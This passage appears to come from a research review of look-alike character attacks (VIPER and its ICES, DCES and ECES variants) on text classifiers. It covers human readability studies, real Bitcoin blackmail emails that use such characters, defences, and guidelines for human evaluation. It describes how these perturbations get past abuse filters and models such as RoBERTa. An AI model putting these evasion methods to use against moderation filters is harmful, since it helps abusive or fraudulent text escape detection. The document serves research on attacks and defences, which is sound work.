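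Some participants judged whether an altered word was believable by what they had seen on Reddit or YouTube. They found "mor0ns" believable but not "ewited" for "edited". So a look-alike character may raise less suspicion if people often see it used, as with a zero for an "o".

Le and colleagues tested only the two most effective attacks with human participants, and VIPER was not one of them. They also list VIPER among the attacks whose designers assume, without testing, that the meaning survives. This overlooks the 2019 recovery experiment, although that experiment measured recovery of characters more directly than recovery of meaning.

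### Look-alike characters in blackmail emails

Criminals do use look-alike characters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, examined emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud between 2017 and 2022. Many threatened to publish embarrassing videos unless the recipient paid. Of 325,580 English sentences, 26,591 (8%) contained visual perturbations. The researchers applied VIPER to the other sentences, using ICES at p = 0.2, which allows a comparison:

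| | Real perturbations | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| Characters changed | 26% | 20% |
| Words changed | 58% | 58% |
| Different substitute characters | 317 | 525 |
| Share of characters changed per sentence | Peaks near 8%, 33% and 67% | One peak |

The three peaks reflect different styles. Sentences near 8% often had accented vowels, those near 33% used Greek letters, and those near 67% mixed several alphabets. The real perturbations changed more characters than VIPER did but not a larger share of the words, so the changes must have been more concentrated in particular words or sentences.

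Lee and colleagues call VIPER's steady rate of replacement "unrealistic", but a researcher can easily fix this by running the program at several values of p. Some blackmailers replaced about two thirds of the characters in their emails, so the high levels of replacement in the 2019 experiment also look less artificial.

VIPER's choice of characters is a more serious problem. The researchers' list of characters altered in the real emails includes all 26 letters but only one digit, 0, which the senders altered six times. In one email, the sender demanded "0.019 btc" and left the amount intact while altering letters in the words around it. A blackmailer has an obvious reason to keep the price readable. ICES is as likely to alter digits as letters, so the annotators in 2019 had to read text with altered digits, which these criminals almost never used. In this respect, the ICES results may underestimate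 how well people can read real messages.

ICES also offers substitutes that a person would be unlikely to choose. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) points out that many of ICES's neighbours for "Q" don't look like a "Q" and are hard even for people to recognise.

The words the attackers altered most often were common ones such as "you" and "to". Lee and colleagues suggest from this that the attackers avoided altering important words too much, but common words would probably top the list even if the attackers had chosen words at random. Testing the idea would require knowing what share of each word's occurrences the attackers altered.

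The emails may also be less varied than their number suggests. A language model trained on 1% of the real perturbed sentences, or about 270, correctly restored 97% of the words in other real sentences. Training on 1% of VIPER's sentences gave only 53%, even though that was about 3,000 sentences. Many of the emails probably reuse the same text and substitutions. People reported them, which suggests that at least some recipients understood the threat, but the data doesn't show how many others gave up reading.

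### How later studies use the 2019 result

In *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022) compared VIPER with their own attack, which replaces whole words. They ran VIPER at p = 0.1 "for better readability" and at p = 0.4 for a better chance of success. They mainly used DCES, which they considered the best compromise between readability and success.

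The 2019 human results provide little support for these choices. By their measure, text is still readable at p = 0.4 and even at 0.8. The experiment didn't test 0.1. A level that low makes sense if the text has to be quick or comfortable to read, but the experiment didn't measure speed or comfort. The 2019 results also favour ECES over DCES as a compromise, at least against models that don't remove accents automatically.

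Rusert and colleagues tested the readability of their own attack by having three crowdworkers rate each of 50 altered tweets. The majority found 70% of the altered tweets easy to read, compared with 74% of the originals. Other workers judged that 62% of the altered tweets fully kept their meaning. The researchers didn't report such a test for VIPER, so their study compares how well the attacks fool classifiers but not how well people can read the results.

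They also tried looking up the Unicode descriptions of unusual characters, a defence that Eger and colleagues had left untested. This reduced the average loss of accuracy under VIPER from 37 percentage points to 7. Le and colleagues found that removing accents cut VIPER's success rate against the language model RoBERTa from nearly 100% to between 5% and 17%, while the spellings collected from people still succeeded at least 77% of the time. An attack therefore isn't necessarily hard to stop just because people recover the text well.

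In *BitAbuse*, Lee and colleagues also took the settings for their 298,989 artificial sentences from the 2019 study, but they report no test of whether people can restore those sentences.

Six annotators are enough to show that some fluent people can restore heavily perturbed news, but too few to estimate what share of people can. If all six had done well and were a random sample of some population, we could say with 95% confidence only that at least 61% of that population would do well (0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61). If 60 out of 60 readers had done well, that lower bound would be 95%. Even the 61% would apply only to people like the annotators, not to social media users in general.

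Six is not unusually few for this field. Dyrmishi and colleagues list 15 papers that introduced text attacks, of which three had no human participants and eight had two to six. Some of these figures may be the number of judges per text instead of the total. For example, their table lists three for HotFlip, where at least three workers labelled each item.

### What a sound human check would report

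Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) propose guidelines for human evaluation that cover the meaning, readability and correct label of an altered text, because even a small change can affect all three. For look-alike characters, a sound check would report:

- **The texts.** Participants should read texts that actually fooled the model, with the same settings and source of substitutes as in the attack. Random versions at the same p may be easier to read.
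- **The readers.** They should resemble the people the attacker wants to reach or deceive. Individual scores would show whether a good average hides a few people who couldn't read the text.
- **Recovery.** The report should give the error rate and exact recovery for both altered and clean text, with a separate count of mistakes that change the meaning.
- **Time.** This matters most when readers can easily ignore the message.
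- **Suspicion.** This question should come last, so that it doesn't prompt participants to look for changes.
- **The label.** If the attack targets an abuse filter, participants should say whether the comment is abusive.

Few attacks require all of this. A test of a disguised insult can leave out suspicion if no moderator is involved, and a test of text that nobody reads can leave out both suspicion and time.

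The wording of the questions also matters. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two texts are "similar", because people may say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They instead asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of another word-swapping attack averaged 2.70, although the creators of both attacks had claimed that the meaning was preserved.

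Human tests cost more than automatic ones, as *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* points out, but they can be small. Rusert and colleagues used three ratings for each of their 50 tweets. With another 50 tweets at each of VIPER's two settings, they could have checked whether p = 0.1 was easier to read than p = 0.4.
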